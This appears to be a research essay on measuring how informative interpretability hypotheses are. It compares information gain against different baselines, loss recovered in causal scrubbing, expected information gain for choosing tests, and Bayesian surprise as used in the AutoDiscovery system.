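The probability π and the surprise S aren't independent if the baseline represents everything the observer believes. If the "case citations" hypothesis predicts that the feature fires on 90% of citations, an observer who gives the hypothesis a probability of 90% must already expect the feature to fire on at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them. An observer who expects it to fire on only 2% can't consistently give the hypothesis a probability above 0.02 / 0.9 ≈ 2.2%. A hypothesis can be both probable and highly surprising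 only relative to a baseline that leaves out some of the observer's beliefs, such as a fixed reference predictor or an older explanation. A ranking by πS therefore needs a baseline that is fixed in advance and described.

### Which baseline?

The base rate is the easiest baseline to compute and to beat. A better baseline is a table of how often the feature fires on each token in the vocabulary. A larger table could cover pairs of adjacent tokens. Building these tables requires no understanding of the network, so a hypothesis that only repeats their contents shouldn't get credit for a discovery.

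Suppose a second feature fires only on the word "of", which makes up 2% of tokens. Suppose also that the token table gains 0.020 bits on the citation feature, because strings like "v." occur mostly in citations.

| Baseline | Gain from "fires on 'of'" | Gain from "case citations" |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Firing rate of each token | 0 | 0.058 |

The claim about "of" is nearly twice as informative as the other claim when both are measured against the base rate, but it adds no information beyond the table, so the other claim ranks higher when the table is the baseline.

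Subtracting a baseline's score can also hide what a hypothesis adds. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Researchers usually train one probe on the activations and another on the word alone, then subtract the second probe's score from the first's. If the activations encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words, the result would be negative, because most words aren't ambiguous and the probe trained on the word alone would do better.

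Hewitt and colleagues instead gave the first probe both the word and the activations. They measured the difference in bits of usable information, as defined by Xu and colleagues. In ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word embeddings, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. With the word included, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. In the twelve-layer transformer RoBERTa, simple subtraction made part-of-speech information appear to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available from the word faded, while the rest persisted into deeper layers.

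The same rule should apply to hypotheses. If the token table gained 0.090 bits on the citation feature, "case citations" by itself would gain 0.012 bits less than the table. An observer who used both could still do better than the table, such as by distinguishing a number in a citation from the same number in a recipe. So q_H should come from an observer who has both the hypothesis and everything in the baseline.

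Often someone has already published an explanation, and the natural question is what a new one adds to it. In the running example, assume that all citations occur in legal text and that the observer uses one explanation at a time, with the accurate firing rates given earlier:

| Baseline | Surprise, "legal text" | Surprise, "case citations" | Gain, "legal text" | Gain, "case citations" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
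| Base rate | 0.053 | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.078 |
| "Legal text" | 0 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.025 |
| "Case citations" | 0.087 | 0 | −0.025 | 0 |

"Case citations" has a gain 0.025 bits higher than "legal text" in every row. When two hypotheses concern the same behavior and their predictions stay fixed, the baseline's log score cancels out, so changing the baseline can't reverse a ranking by gain. Changing the baseline does reverse the ranking by surprise. If "case citations" is the published account, replacing it with the vaguer "legal text" scores 0.087 bits of surprise, more than either explanation scored against the base rate, even though the replacement makes predictions worse.

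Gain is therefore much safer than surprise for choosing among rival explanations of one feature. Comparing explanations of different features requires equally strong baselines, as the "of" example shows. Almost any correct explanation of a feature that nobody has studied will look impressive, because the baseline is weak.

The baseline could also be the strongest available predictor, such as Chen's small network, which made its predictions without an explanation. In the limit as such a baseline approaches the true behavior p, the identity above implies that no hypothesis can have a positive gain, and predictive surprise becomes D(q_H‖p), which measures only the hypothesis's error. The extreme case is a copy of the network under study, which predicts the network's behavior perfectly without explaining it.

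A black-box baseline can show whether an explanation is needed for prediction, but it measures understanding poorly. It is more informative when the behavior to predict is the effect of an intervention. There is no particular reason to expect a predictor trained on ordinary text to predict the effect of disabling an attention head, but a correct hypothesis about the mechanism may imply it.

Researchers also use a network with random weights as a baseline. They run the whole procedure for finding and explaining features on both the random network and the trained one, then compare the scores. The random network can't supply q_B because it doesn't predict the trained network's behavior. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that the features of randomized networks tended to fire on one or a few particular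 tokens, a pattern that a token table would capture.

The gap between a trained model and a randomly initialized one depends on the score used. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, reports that probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained model's activations and 84% on those of a randomly initialized model. Without the 84% baseline, a reader might credit training with far more than the 10 points it added.

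When scoring explanations of many different features, a token table is a reasonable minimum baseline, because it is easy to compute and explanations then get no credit for restating which words activate a feature. If a published explanation exists, the observer should have that too.

### Loss recovered in causal scrubbing

The best-known normalized score for hypotheses about mechanisms depends heavily on its baseline. It comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which introduced a test based on swapping activations. If a hypothesis implies that part of a network encodes only whether a string begins with an open parenthesis, one can replace that part's activation with its activation on any other string that matches in this respect. The network should perform as well as before if the hypothesis is correct. If the hypothesis implies that a part is irrelevant, its activation can come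 from any input.

Causal scrubbing makes a random selection of these permitted swaps throughout the network, all at the same time, and measures the average loss of the resulting "scrubbed" model. The score is

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

The percentage of loss recovered is 100% if the scrubbed model does exactly as well as the original, and 0% if it does only as well as the random baseline. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines the baseline loss, L_random, as the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the model's outputs. This loss is higher than that of a calibrated guess with no information, because the outputs stay just as confident but no longer relate to the labels. The appendix justifies this baseline by saying that the aim is to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, and that someone with no idea why could only propose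 that inputs and outputs are unrelated.

Redwood applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The original model had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the labels raised it to 4.30. Because 26% of the strings were balanced, a predictor that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57. The last column shows the scores recalculated with that predictor as the baseline.

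| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Recovered, shuffled labels as baseline | Recovered, constant predictor as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the numbers of open and closed parentheses, and a third checks their order | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with an open parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| As above, with details of how all three heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

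The same experiment can score 72%, which suggests a mostly correct account, or −113%, which suggests a useless one. The higher score has some justification, because the scrubbed model is very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss, and lowering its confidence might make it better than the constant predictor. But the 72% alone doesn't show that a constant would have had less than half the loss.

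The choice of baseline doesn't change the order of the three hypotheses, because both columns rescale the same losses. But it makes percentages from different experiments hard to compare. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the baseline is a model whose induction heads receive unrelated text while everything else runs normally. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so there was only 0.053 of loss to recover.

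The standard account of induction, with its single previous-token head, recovered 35% of the loss. A refined account that also let the heads use other first-layer heads and the last three tokens recovered 76%. Two further refinements recovered 91% and 86%, and the more specific one had the lower score. If the baseline had been shuffled labels, and shuffling had raised the loss to 5, even the standard account would have recovered 99%, because all of these hypotheses leave most of the model intact.

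According to the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, the percentage can exceed 100% or be negative, and is "not very meaningful as a fraction". It exceeds 100% when the swaps improve the model's performance, and it is negative when they make the model worse than the baseline. One of the method's authors later wrote "I don't really know what those numbers mean" in a comment about the scores for induction and parentheses.

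Even a score of 100% doesn't establish that a hypothesis is right. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that should output 1 if its two input bits differ, but always returns the first bit. The test doesn't reject the false hypothesis that the model returns the second bit, because the swaps lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others, so the average stays at 0.5, the same as the original model's.

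Information gain would reveal the mistake if the observer had to predict the model's own outputs. On the input 01, the model returns 0 and the hypothesis predicts 1. Causal scrubbing misses this because it compares two average losses on the task. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, which shows the differences that cancel out in the averages.

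Other scores for circuits have a baseline implicit in how researchers remove the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reexamined a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score is the share of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one that remains after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. The researchers who discovered the circuit did this by replacing the outside activations with averages over similar sentences, and reported a score of 87%.

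Miller and colleagues tried taking replacement activations from single sentences instead of averages, cutting individual connections instead of whole components, and ablating at every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts, instead of dividing one average by another, also raised the score substantially. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

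Miller and colleagues then looked at circuits whose workings are known because a compiler wrote the weights. One computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, as Khan and colleagues' test circuit does. A connection in that circuit carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which suggests the connection isn't part of the circuit, but replacing it with zeros (zero ablation) destroys the position information, which makes the connection look essential. Earlier work had concluded that three circuit-finding algorithms failed to recover the circuit fully, but it used zero ablation to define the correct answer while the algorithms used activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

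## The information expected from testing a hypothesis

Predictive surprise can be calculated before a test, but it does not account for how reliable the test is. To decide whether a test is worth running, the observer has to consider both its reliability and what they already believe. Expected information gain combines the two. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision.

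Let T be whether the hypothesis is true and R the result of the test. Expected information gain is their mutual information:

EIG = I(T;R) = H(T) − Σ p(r) H(T|r)

This is the observer's uncertainty about the hypothesis before the test, minus the average uncertainty left afterwards. It also equals the average shift in belief. The beliefs p(t|r) that the observer might hold after the test must average out to the current belief p(t), so we can write H(T) as −Σ p(r) Σ p(t|r) log₂ p(t). The subtraction then gives

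EIG = Σ p(r) Σ p(t|r) log₂ [p(t|r) / p(t)] = Σ p(r) D( P(T|r) ‖ P(T) )

which is the KL divergence between the beliefs after and before the result, averaged over the possible results. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) lists a third equivalent form, the reduction in uncertainty about the result from knowing whether the hypothesis is true:

EIG = H(R) − Σ p(t) H(R|t)

This form is usually the easiest to calculate, because it needs only a prior and the test's error rates.

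*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) obtains the same quantity from the log score. If an observer has to state a probability that the hypothesis is true, the EIG is how much they expect their log score to improve if they see the test result first. Information gain is also an improvement in log score, but for predictions of the network's behavior rather than of whether the hypothesis is true.

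### A test that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The table shows what an observer can expect from it with three priors. Each shift is the KL divergence, in bits, between the observer's beliefs after and before that result.

| Prior | Chance of a positive result | Belief after positive | Belief after negative | Shift after positive | Shift after negative | EIG |
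|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 99.4% | 67.9% | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.115 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.531 |
| 5% | 14% | 32.1% | 0.6% | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.115 |

The near-certainty and the long shot have the same EIG, because each has a 14% chance of an unexpected result that would shift beliefs by 0.53 bits. A positive result, however, would shift beliefs by 0.05 bits for the near-certainty and 0.53 bits for the long shot, which would still be more likely false than true.

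An unexpected result can also leave the observer less certain. A negative result for the 95% hypothesis raises the entropy of the observer's beliefs from 0.29 to 0.91 bits. The shift in belief is still positive, because KL divergence can't be negative. The reduction in entropy and the shift in belief are equal only on average.

If a laboratory uses the same 90% test on every hypothesis, ranking the hypotheses by EIG is the same as ranking them by how close their priors are to 50%. The ranking favors open questions, and a hypothesis does not rank higher for being true or for making useful predictions.

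### Learning the mechanism and learning the behavior

An experiment can settle whether a hypothesis is true without improving anyone's predictions of the model's ordinary behavior. Suppose researchers agree that a model completes the sentence about John buying flowers with "Mary", but are evenly divided over which of two groups of attention heads produces that answer. Switching off one group identifies the right group 90% of the time, so the EIG of this test is 0.53 bits. Both hypotheses predict the same names on every ordinary prompt, so the researchers learn nothing about those outputs, but they do learn what removing that group would do, which matters if they plan to edit the model.

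There is a general limit behind this example. Let Z be some future behavior. If the test result bears on Z only through the truth of the hypothesis, then

I(Z;R) ≤ I(T;Z)

so no test can teach more about the behavior than the observer would learn by being told whether the hypothesis is true. In the example, that is zero bits.

Such cases may be common. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work on networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could generally reproduce the same behavior, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Hu and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders also don't break a model's activity into a unique set of features.

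Conversely, measuring how often a new feature fires on random text helps an observer predict its firing better, but doesn't help them choose between explanations that imply the same overall rate, as "legal text" and "case citations" do in the running example.

Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, distinguish these targets. They use Lindley's measure for information about the parameter, the unknown quantity in a statistical model, and a separate measure for information about future observations. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, further divide the information about unknown quantities in the model. Their simulated agent has to discover the rule for choosing correctly among three balls, and it sees a ball's color only when it looks at that ball. They calculate separately how much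 an action is expected to reveal about the present state of the puzzle, the model's parameters and the rule.

In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) describes an agent that learns equations for systems such as chemical reactions. Murphy grades it on predictions for new experiments, because different mechanisms can make similar predictions. But the agent chooses experiments by approximating how much each should reveal about which candidate model is right, because that is easier to calculate than how much each should reveal about the system's behavior. For one reaction, after 15 experiments, it returned the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors. The error was 0.033, within the pass mark of 0.05, so the formula predicted well enough even though it misdescribed the mechanism.

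### Rival hypotheses

The 90% test assumed that a false hypothesis passes one time in ten. In practice, that number is hard to justify for a single hypothesis. For example, if the hypothesis that a feature fires only on "can't" is false, the feature might fire on every negative contraction, or on "can" as well, and these alternatives predict different results. An observer who lists the alternatives and derives a prediction from each no longer has to guess what results to expect if the hypothesis is false.

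With several rivals m, exactly one of which is true,

EIG = H( Σ p(m) P(R|m) ) − Σ p(m) H( P(R|m) )

The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the result. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew which rival hypothesis was right. A test scores well when the rival hypotheses each assign high probability to different results.

Take three equally probable explanations of the contraction feature. Suppose each gives a 95% chance of firing on words it covers and 5% on words it doesn't, except that all three give 50% for the misspelling "cant". The observer can test one word:

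| Test word | "Contractions in n't" | "Only can't" | "Can and can't" | Uncertainty about the result | Uncertainty if the right rival were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can't | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| won't | 95% | 5% | 5% | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| can | 5% | 5% | 95% | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| cant | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The test on "can't" would confirm all three explanations, so it would not distinguish between them. The result for "cant" is the hardest to predict, but it is equally hard to predict under every explanation, so it would not help us tell which is right.

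The best test also changes as results come in. If the feature doesn't activate on "won't", testing a second sentence with "won't" has an EIG of 0.09 bits, while the EIG of a sentence with "can" rises to 0.71 bits because the two remaining explanations make different predictions about it.

All of this assumes the right explanation is on the list. Murphy's agent checks this assumption by comparing its best model's predictions with new results. If the errors are too large, it prompts a language model for more candidates, then recalculates the probabilities. A list of explanations for a feature should also include combinations, such as "code or medical terms", since a feature may respond to unrelated things.

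### Contrastive tests without probabilities

InterpAgent, an agent system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando described in May 2026, also keeps competing explanations of a feature. It writes contrastive tests, which pair prompts that should activate the feature with matched controls. It orders the explanations by their average rank across its seven metrics, then proposes revisions aimed at the weakest metrics.

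Unlike an EIG calculation, InterpAgent gives the explanations no probabilities, and it scores them after the tests instead of scoring possible tests beforehand. It also writes the prompts for one explanation at a time, so a set of matched controls can show that an explanation is better than none but may contain no prompt on which two rival explanations make different predictions.

Averaging ranks also discards the size of each difference. For one feature of the language model Gemma 2 2B, the explanation "coding snippets and equations" separated its prompts from the controls with an effect size of 13.07, and the next best explanation had 8.54. Both that gap and the one between 1.22 and 0.99 further down count as one place. Five of the six explanations had perfect scores on both detection and fuzzing, so neither test could distinguish those five. The system flagged the feature as having more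 than one meaning because different explanations remained competitive. An observer using EIG would next look for prompts for which those explanations make different predictions.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation beat the original for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the explanations, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance if all five explanations were equally good. These win rates are therefore poor evidence that the revisions improved the explanations.

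### Language models that choose experiments

Other agents leave the choice of experiment to a language model's judgment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes one built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of circuits. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, states three to five plausible hypotheses, and proposes experiments with a reason for each.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, compared that kind of judgment with an explicit calculation of EIG. Their main test was the game of 20 Questions, in which a language model tries to identify an animal, celebrity or thing by asking a second language model yes-or-no questions. Their method repeats four steps:

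1. The questioner proposes possible targets. The program discards any that conflict with earlier answers and gives the rest equal probability.
2. The questioner proposes candidate questions.
3. For every question and target, the questioner gives the probability of each answer, from which the program calculates the question's EIG.
4. The program asks the question with the highest EIG.

This raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points across all setups, compared with simply prompting the model to ask informative questions. The table shows results for GPT-4o, with 100 targets in each category. The standard errors are about 3 to 5 points.

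| How the program or model chose the question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked for an informative question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model picked from the same kind of candidates as the full method | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Highest uncertainty about the answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Highest EIG, using the model's unfiltered beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Highest EIG, full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

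GPT-4o did much worse when it judged for itself which candidate question was most informative. This is some reason to doubt that agents choose their own experiments well, although GPT-4o is old and newer models may do better.

The third row shows the mistake of testing whatever is hardest to predict. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking someone's favorite ice cream to learn which films they like. The answer is hard to predict but gives no information about their taste in films. In an experiment on film recommendations, choosing questions only by how uncertain their answers were did no better than simple prompting. The full calculation needs no extra calls to the language model, because both terms of the formula use the same answer probabilities.

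*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models choose experiments in ten simulated settings, including the spread of a disease and people's choices between money now and more money later. The researchers wrote the simulators, so they could use a nested sampling method to estimate each experiment's expected information gain (EIG) about the hidden parameters. A model's regret is the gap between the EIG of its chosen experiments and that of the best of 100 random ones. This standard is lenient because the best possible experiment may not be among the 100.

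Of six language models, GPT-4o had the lowest regret and also predicted well in several settings. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted well in some settings but had higher regret, so predicting well didn't guarantee that a model would choose good experiments.

After ten experiments, models often predicted better if Gandhi and colleagues hadn't told them what the numbers represented. Models that had the description sometimes made a strong assumption, such as that a signal fades symmetrically around the origin, and kept it after further experiments. In the setting about money, prediction errors grew with more experiments. Calculating EIG involves assuming that the observer revises beliefs correctly, so an observer who doesn't can learn little from an experiment with high EIG.

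Neither study is about the internals of a neural network. In 20 Questions, the answers are usually clear and the competing hypotheses are easy to list, but two explanations of an attention head may overlap, and an experiment to distinguish them may give ambiguous results.

### Invented priors

The usual objection to EIG is that the priors are invented. A doctor can look up how common a disease is, but nobody keeps comparable records for claims about attention heads. The accuracy of Khan and colleagues' agent varied so much with the underlying language model that it could justify almost any prior. *The theory of Information and statistical inference. I*, an older paper that Cambridge University Press put online in 2016, tried to measure the information in an experiment without assigning probabilities to hypotheses, though it notes that Lindley thought Bayesian ideas were probably necessary.

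Lindley used his measure to compare certain pairs of experiments without specifying a prior. For example, a 95% test is at least as informative as a 90% test whatever the prior, because an observer could turn it into a 90% test by reversing each result with probability 1/18.

When the prior does matter, the observer can calculate EIG over a range of priors and see whether the ranking changes. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) takes this approach, treating EIG as a function of both the experiment and the prior. Consider three tests with different error rates:

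| Test | Passes a true hypothesis | Passes a false hypothesis | EIG at a 5% prior | EIG at a 50% prior | EIG at a 95% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99% | 30% | 0.078 | 0.457 | 0.142 |
| Balanced | 90% | 10% | 0.115 | 0.531 | 0.115 |
| Strict | 70% | 1% | 0.142 | 0.457 | 0.078 |

The strict test is best for an unlikely hypothesis, because passing it would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, and the lenient test is best for a nearly certain one, because failing it would be strong evidence against it. An observer who knows only that the prior is between 5% and 95% could use a maximin rule, choosing the test with the highest minimum EIG over that range. For a fixed test, EIG is a concave function of the prior, so the minimum is always at one end of the range. The balanced test has the highest minimum, 0.115 bits, compared with 0.078 for the other two. If the observer can narrow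 the range to between 5% and 30%, the strict test has the highest minimum.

This reply works better for choosing tests than for ranking hypotheses. When every hypothesis gets the same 90% test, their EIGs differ only because their priors do. A hypothesis whose prior is somewhere between 20% and 80% has an EIG of at least 0.36 bits and ranks above one whose prior is at most 5%. But two hypotheses that could each have any prior between 5% and 50% can't be ranked.

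The test's accuracy is often a guess too, and it can matter more than the prior. At a prior of 50%, a test that is right 70% of the time has an EIG of 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of the 0.53 bits from a 90% test. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs gave completely opposite results for the same neurons. If two tests always give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their accuracies add up to 100%, so they can't both be right 90% of the time. Researchers can measure accuracy on circuits they already understand, such as the compiled ones that Miller and colleagues used, but those may be much easier to test than circuits in a trained language model.

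## Bayesian surprise measured on a language model's beliefs

Expected information gain is an average over results that the observer hasn't seen yet. Once a test has produced a result r, the observer can measure how far that one result moved their beliefs. This measure comes from research on vision, where Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, defined it in 2005 as

S(r) = D( P(M|r) ‖ P(M) ) = Σ P(m|r) log₂ [P(m|r) / P(m)]

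The sum runs over the hypotheses m that the observer considers possible. The total is the shift in belief calculated earlier for each result of the 90% test, such as the 0.53 bits when a hypothesis with a 5% prior passes. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow", with one wow for each doubling of belief in a hypothesis.

Bayesian surprise depends on who observes the data and when. *Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010) reports that it falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples the observer has already learned from. Someone estimating how often a feature fires should therefore learn about a tenth as much from the thousandth token as from the hundredth.

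It also differs from surprisal. Suppose a feature's exact pattern of activations on a page had a probability of one in a thousand under each of two rival explanations. The surprisal is about 10 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero, because the pattern doesn't favor either explanation. (For a similar reason, snow on a television screen soon stops being surprising.)

Itti and Baldi tested the measure on people watching video clips. They found that 72% of gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average. Their surprise model scored 0.7 at predicting where people looked, compared with 0.5 for chance, 0.6 for a simpler measure of contrast, and 0.8 for other viewers' gaze. But what attracts someone's gaze is very different from what deserves a scientist's time. The main evidence on whether surprise identifies what deserves a scientist's time comes from a system that analyzes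 scientific data.

### Asking a language model the same question ten times

In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches a dataset for findings that surprise a language model. The user supplies data but no research question. Agents propose an experiment, write a hypothesis that predicts its result, then write, run and review the analysis code.

The system represents the observer's belief as a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Here the number is the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a+b) and gets narrower as a and b grow. For each hypothesis, the system does the following:

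1. Before the analysis, it asks the language model n times whether the hypothesis is true. If k of the answers are "true", the prior is Beta(1+k, 1+n−k).
2. After the analysis, it shows the model the results and asks n more times. It adds the new "true" and "false" answers to the old ones, which gives the posterior.
3. It calculates the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior.
4. It records a surprise if the mean belief has moved from one side of 0.5 to the other.
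5. It passes this yes-or-no signal to a search procedure, which decides where to look next.

Agarwal and colleagues call the signal in step 4 "surprisal", although it isn't the −log₂ p of an outcome.

Take the feature that Neuronpedia describes as detecting negative contractions. Suppose the observer is a language model that has read this description, and it answers "true" 8 times out of 10. We then show it that the feature fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't", and it answers "true" only once. The prior is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The posterior is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45. The KL divergence of Beta(a′, b′) from Beta(a, b) is

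ln[B(a,b)/B(a′,b′)] + (a′−a)ψ(a′) + (b′−b)ψ(b′) − (a′+b′−a−b)ψ(a′+b′)

where B is the beta function and ψ the digamma function, both available in standard statistics software. In this case it comes to

8.871 + 2.252 + 21.984 − 30.681 ≈ 2.43 nats

A nat, the unit for natural logarithms, equals 1.44 bits, so the surprise is 3.5 bits. If we instead treated 0.75 and 0.45 as simple probabilities that the hypothesis is true, as in the 90% test, the surprise would be only 0.29 bits. The 3.5-bit figure measures how little two fairly narrow distributions overlap, and we can't compare it with the figures for expected information gain.

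The posterior mean is 0.45, even though the model rejected the hypothesis in nine of its ten answers after the test, because the ten answers from before the test count just as much. An ordinary Bayesian calculation weighs evidence by how probable the results are under each hypothesis. Here, a study of 20 patients has the same weight as one of 20,000 if the model answers the same way after reading them.

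Agarwal and colleagues justify combining the model's answers from before and after it sees evidence with an experiment on one hypothesis, "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan". GPT-4o's mean belief in it was 0.96. After they showed it 25 supporting and 25 contradictory facts, its answers averaged 0.51, as if its earlier belief had no influence. Pooling the two sets of answers gave a mean of 0.74. The drop to 0.51 is a good reason not to use the second set alone as the posterior. But 0.74 is just the midpoint of the two averages, and it would have been the same after 5,000 facts if the second average had stayed at 0.51.

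### Why the belief has to cross one half

Now suppose the model answers "true" ten times before the test and ten times after it. Its opinion hasn't changed, but the distribution goes from Beta(11, 1) to Beta(21, 1), and the KL divergence is

ln(21/11) − 10/21 ≈ 0.17 nats

The second ten answers are repeated samples of one model's opinion, so they add no evidence about the world. The formula treats them as fresh observations, which makes the observer appear to have become more certain. Taking more samples doesn't fix this, since the divergence is 0.19 nats with 30 unanimous answers each time.

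The crossing rule removes these false surprises, since the mean stays above 0.5 throughout. It also introduces some odd rankings:

| "True" before, of 10 | "True" after, of 10 | Mean before | Mean after | KL divergence in nats | Counts as a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.43 | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.28 | No |
| 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.17 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.13 | Yes |

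The smallest shift in the table counts as a surprise because the rule accepts any movement away from a mean of exactly 0.5, but the second largest shift does not count. If the observer starts with ten "true" answers, only ten "false" answers afterwards count as a surprise.

The rule is also unreliable when the model is undecided. If a model has a 50% chance of answering "true" each time, both before and after the test, random variation alone would produce a recorded surprise 39% of the time with 10 samples per round. With 30 samples, the number Agarwal and colleagues used for GPT-4o, this would happen 35% of the time. For a model that answers "true" 80% of the time in both rounds, it would happen about 3% of the time with 10 samples.

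The share of "true" answers may also not match the model's confidence. A person who thinks a claim is 75% likely would probably say "true" every time when asked. Language models may do something similar, and the sampling settings can exaggerate the effect. Agarwal and colleagues sampled beliefs at a temperature of 0.7, which favors the more likely answer. If a model's unadjusted probability of answering "true" is 75%, this setting raises it to 83%.

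In February 2026 they revised the method to deal with several of these problems. The model now chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", which score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. It can also decline to comment, which helps separate ignorance from conflicting evidence. Ten answers of "uncertain" give Beta(6, 6), while ten refusals leave the flat Beta(1, 1) unchanged. If the model then answers "definitely true" ten times, the mean rises to 0.73 in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

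The revision also lets users choose how much weight the evidence gets. It replaces the KL divergence with the change in the mean, and the yes-or-no signal with a graded one.

*Introducing AutoDiscovery* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) gives an example from breast cancer, the hypothesis that tumors with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA have mutations in the gene TP53 less often than chance would predict. The language model's mean belief in the hypothesis rose from 0.50 to 0.82 after the analysis. The original formula could not move a neutral belief past 0.75, so the same evidence can look more or less surprising depending on the software version.

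### What a search for surprise finds

Bayesian surprise requires a result, so it can't rank untested hypotheses. AutoDiscovery uses the surprises it has already found to choose which line of inquiry to extend. It arranges its hypotheses in a tree, and each new one builds on the experiments above it. For a dataset on hurricanes, Agarwal and colleagues show a tree with hypotheses about whether wind speed predicts property damage and whether the femininity of a hurricane's name does. The search gives each branch H the score

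U(H) = (surprises in the branch) / N(H) + C √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H))

N counts visits, and the constant C sets how strongly the search favors branches it has rarely visited. With C = 1 and a parent visited six times, a branch with two surprises in four visits scores 1.45, while a branch with no surprises in one visit scores 1.89, so the search visits the second branch next.

Agarwal and colleagues ran this search on 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioral science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5–29% more surprises than four simpler search methods, and found more than any of them on 17 of the datasets. Two annotators checked a sample of 175 experiments from one dataset and judged about 98% of them valid and correctly implemented.

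The tree search may have found more surprises mainly because it produced fewer duplicate hypotheses, and only partly because of the surprise signal. When Agarwal and colleagues counted all distinct hypotheses, surprising or not, they saw nearly the same pattern across the search methods. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, a greedy search that always extended the best branch did as well as the tree search. They suggest this is because the reasoning model proposed fewer duplicates.

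They also asked people to rate more than 500 hypotheses from searches guided by four signals. For three of them, the system asked the language model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers as the signal.

| Signal that guided the search | Surprising to annotators | Average interest rating | Average utility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
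| Model says it is surprised | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model finds it interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model finds it useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is good evidence that measuring a change in belief works much better than asking a model whether it is surprised. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Annotators in the survey gave their belief in each hypothesis only once, and not again after seeing a result, so they were presumably counted as surprised when the data contradicted that belief. If so, an annotator who guessed at random would be counted as surprised about half the time.

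The paper's abstract calls the annotators domain experts. They had at least a master's degree in a technical field, but many weren't familiar with the dataset, and they typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Familiarity made little difference. The rate was 64% for annotators with low familiarity and 62% for those with high familiarity. (The overall 67% is higher than the rate for any of the three familiarity groups, so it can't be a simple average of them.)

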